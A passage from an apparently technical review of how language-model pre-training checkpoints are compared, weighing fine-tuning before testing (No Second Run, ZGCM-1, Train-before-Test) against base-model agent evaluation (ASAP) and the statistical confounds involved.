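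The team did not repeat any fine-tuning with another seed, and it warns against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The trends are more reliable than this warning suggests, because each tuned score comes from a separate fine-tuning run, so noise from fine-tuning should scatter the scores around the trend. A straight line fitted to all the tuned checkpoints in each interval rises by 1.2 points in the first and 1.8 in the second. The scores deviate from these lines by about 0.3 and 0.4 points, and both slopes are more than four times their standard errors.

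A more serious problem is that the two averages come from different benchmarks. The untuned average includes seven tests of common sense and simple knowledge, such as HellaSwag and PIQA, while the tuned average includes competition mathematics and harder programming problems. The model may have stopped improving on the first kind of test but continued improving on the second, which would make the averages diverge even if fine-tuning revealed nothing. Six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, appear in both sets. Comparing tuned and untuned scores on those six alone would largely show whether the divergence comes from fine-tuning or from the choice of benchmarks.

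The learning rate is another possible explanation. The run held its rate constant for 11.5 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning usually uses a much lower rate, so it may have some of the same effect as learning-rate decay. If that effect grew during training, as it did in the OpenEuroLLM experiments, part of the rise in tuned scores could be progress that decay on ordinary text would also have revealed. However, fine-tuning does not necessarily make up for missing decay. In *EvoLM*, mid-run checkpoints still did worse after fine-tuning than models that had completed their schedules.

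### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

*No Second Run* also compares how the two averages rank the checkpoints. Spearman's rank correlation between them is 0.796 for the 13 checkpoints from the first stage and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. Both figures are rough because there are so few checkpoints. The 95% interval for the later checkpoints' correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, and the difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant.

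The higher correlation is also largely due to the wide range of checkpoints in the first group. The group's seven earliest checkpoints, from before the plateau, score lowest on both averages, as they would on almost any two tests. Among the six checkpoints on the plateau, the correlation is −0.55. Six points are too few to show that the relationship reverses, but the untuned average clearly did not help rank these checkpoints.

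Noise accounts for some of the disagreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning. The checkpoint at step 159,000 ranks first before fine-tuning and third after, while the one at step 210,000 moves from sixth to first. Their tuned scores differ by only 0.61 points, less than twice the standard deviation expected from the scatter around the trend. In the *MaP* experiments, too, many of the changes in order after fine-tuning depended on how the untuned models were scored.

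The tuned average follows the order of training more closely than the untuned average. Its rank correlation with the training step is 0.96 in both groups, compared with 0.84 and 0.42 for the untuned average. If later checkpoints are better, the tuned average tracks progress better here. The correlations don't show whether the difference comes from the fine-tuning or from the choice of benchmarks.

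The two groups of checkpoints had different amounts of fine-tuning, so their scores do not form one trajectory. The average score after tuning was 66.83 for the step 210,000 checkpoint, which was tuned for two epochs, and 69.62 for the step 225,000 checkpoint, which was tuned for one. If a second epoch helps, the 2.8-point difference understates the gain between the two checkpoints. Tuning a few checkpoints near the boundary for one epoch and for two would show how large the understatement is.

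### A procedure that changes along the trajectory

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy, has the same problem within a single trajectory. The team fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a 7.4-billion-parameter model on the same set of examples. Fine-tuning lasted two epochs for the checkpoints from general pre-training and the first four from mid-training, but three for the last mid-training checkpoint.

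| Benchmark | Tuned score, end of general pre-training (%) | Tuned score, end of mid-training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35.83 | 74.12 | +38.3 |
| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) | 43.29 | 73.78 | +30.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.57 | 72.64 | +43.1 |
| MMLU | 44.17 | 72.63 | +28.5 |

An extra epoch is unlikely to explain gains of 28 to 43 points, so the model almost certainly became a better starting point for fine-tuning during mid-training. The change over the last 23% of mid-training is much less certain, because the third epoch coincides with it. The team describes the results as diagnostic evidence, not a strictly matched experiment.

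The short fine-tuning may also have hidden some of the model's knowledge. The team tested untuned checkpoints too, and the last five from general pre-training averaged 59.52% on a sample of 1,425 MMLU questions, about 15 points higher than the tuned score at the end of that phase. The two tests may not have used the same questions or scoring, but if they are comparable, more than half of the 28-point rise only brought the model back to its untuned level.

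Two epochs of fine-tuning may have been too few for a model that had never been trained to follow instructions. The later checkpoints had already seen instruction and reasoning examples during mid-training. Giving every checkpoint the same amount of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that they are equally prepared unless that amount is enough for each one to learn the format.

### Agreement between benchmarks

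If fine-tuning removes differences in preparation, benchmarks should rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 finished models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training questions. They made five passes through these questions at each of three learning rates, then used a separate set of questions to choose which version to keep. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added weights.

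They then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without fine-tuning and about 88% of the time with it. Putting five solved examples in the prompt had a smaller effect, raising the average τ to 0.61.

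Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method to select checkpoints during pre-training, but they did not test it on checkpoints of a single run. Their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from that range of sizes. τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28 among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and from 0.25 to 0.30 among the Yi models, which had similar amounts of pre-training. Late checkpoints of one run differ even less in size and training, so benchmarks may well rank them differently even after fine-tuning.

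The eight Pythia models, which were trained on the same data, gave a more encouraging result, with τ rising from 0.25 to 0.88. But the largest has about 170 times as many weights as the smallest, so they too are much easier to tell apart than neighbouring checkpoints.

The selection of benchmarks also favours the method somewhat. Zhang and colleagues excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. The result therefore applies to benchmarks on which fine-tuning improves most models' scores.

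### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

The main objection to all these studies is that fine-tuning may teach the ability it is supposed to reveal. Training on thousands of worked solutions can teach a model some mathematics as well as how to write an answer. As with a prompt, the effect of fine-tuning cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same at both checkpoints. If the later checkpoint learns more from the same examples, it will score higher after fine-tuning even if both had the same ability before.

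Some results in *No Second Run* suggest that fine-tuning adds a good deal to a model's ability. In a separate experiment, *No Second Run* fine-tuned models for software repair and tested them during fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repair tasks, 801-30B scored 26.95% after 30 steps and 43.37% after 1,922. A model that only needed to learn the answer format would probably have levelled off much sooner.

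Zhang and colleagues reply with a measurement that involves no fine-tuning. They ranked the models by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv written in 2025, after the models came out. Among models without instruction tuning, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. They conclude that the benchmark rankings reflect something already present in the models before fine-tuning.

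The correlation is good evidence that fine-tuning does not rank the models arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that they already had the abilities the benchmarks test. Larger models with more training usually predict text better, and they may also learn more from the same examples, so either existing ability or faster learning could produce the correlation.

The distinction matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know when during pre-training an ability appeared, but less to a developer who plans to fine-tune the model anyway, since a checkpoint that learns faster is more useful to them.

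### Controls that would separate the two

Varying the amount of fine-tuning data is probably the most informative control. Learning an answer format should take few examples, while learning a subject should take many. In this invented example, a later checkpoint leads by 6 points after the full fine-tuning, for either of two reasons:

| Share of the fine-tuning data | Earlier checkpoint (%) | Later checkpoint, if it already knew more (%) | Later checkpoint, if it learns faster (%) |
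|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| 10% | 45 | 51 | 48 |
| 100% | 50 | 56 | 56 |

If the later checkpoint already had more of the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning, its lead appears after very few examples and stays the same as more are added, whereas if it learns faster, its lead grows with the number of examples. Real results would probably be a mixture of the two. If the task's format takes many examples to learn, knowledge from pre-training could also appear to come from fine-tuning.

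*No Second Run* provides a formula for measuring this. If N is the amount of fine-tuning and N₀ is the amount at the first test, the team fits

score = b + k × log₁₀(N ÷ N₀)

Here b is the fitted score at the first test and k is the number of points gained each time the amount of fine-tuning increases tenfold. On BFCL, a test of how well models use software functions, 801-30B started at 31.32% and Qwen3-30B at 40.04%. But k was 8.62 for 801-30B and 3.33 for Qwen3, and 801-30B finished ahead, with 48.65% against 46.26%. Testing after only a short fine-tuning run would have ranked Qwen3 higher. The team has so far used the formula only to compare different models and leaves comparing checkpoints within one run to future work.

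Researchers can also give a very early checkpoint the same fine-tuning as the later ones. If a model with only 10 billion tokens of pre-training scored nearly as well, most of the tuned score would come from the fine-tuning. The earliest 801-30B checkpoint in the comparison had already trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. After two epochs of fine-tuning, it scored 62.22%, within 5 points of the checkpoint at 7 trillion. The model may have learned most of the relevant skills by 2.1 trillion tokens, or the fine-tuning may have supplied them. Fine-tuning a much earlier checkpoint would help distinguish between these explanations.

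A third control is to fine-tune on examples that teach only the format, such as easy questions that every checkpoint can already answer. Tests of obscure facts are useful for the same reason. Fine-tuning on mathematics cannot teach a model where a minor poet was born, so if a later checkpoint does better on such questions after fine-tuning, it must have learned the facts in pre-training. Researchers could also test the learning-rate explanation by using decayed branches like those of LLM-jp-4.

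### Testing agents without fine-tuning

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning every checkpoint is expensive and changes the model being evaluated. Their method, ASAP, leaves the weights unchanged and tests whether a base model can act as an agent, working through a task by issuing commands and reading the results.

ASAP presents the task as a log for the model to continue. The first three steps come from another model's attempt at the same task, and the researchers checked that these steps do not reveal the solution. The base model then writes its reasoning and a command, and a program runs the command and adds the output to the log. This cycle repeats for up to 30 steps. The model gets one hint if it submits its work without changing any file, and one if it keeps repeating a command.

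The researchers tested nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, with eight attempts per task. For four stages of pre-training, they compared a checkpoint two thirds of the way through with one at the end:

| Stage | Main feature | Change in ASAP score (points) | Change in conventional benchmark average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
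| 1 | General text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Learning-rate decay, better data | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | First examples of agents at work, longer texts | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | Still longer texts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that ASAP is much more sensitive to progress in agentic ability than conventional benchmarks are. Larger changes in score are not enough to establish that, because the two scores may also differ in noise. Random variation between attempts could give the stage 4 difference a standard error of up to about 1 point, so that gain may not be real. The stage 3 gain is far too large to be explained by this variation.

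The largest rise came between the end of stage 2 and the end of stage 3, when the share of attempts that solved the task went from 10.15% to 27.30%. According to the logs, the model became better both at completing a repair and at getting it right. The share of attempts that produced a usable change to the code rose from 36% to 64%, and the share of those changes that solved the task rose from about 28% to 43%.

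The logs do not show what caused the improvement, because Stage 3 introduced the examples of agents and the longer texts together. The examples gave the model practice in the kind of task that ASAP tests. Testing checkpoints without fine-tuning them removes one source of such practice, but the pre-training data can still provide it.

Qin and colleagues also compared ASAP with fine-tuning on four finished base models, giving each the same 70,000 examples. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the gaps between models depended heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-9B led Qwen3-30B by 14.5 points under ASAP and by 5.0 points after fine-tuning. Two checkpoints could also appear far apart by one method and close together by the other, even if both methods agree on which is better.
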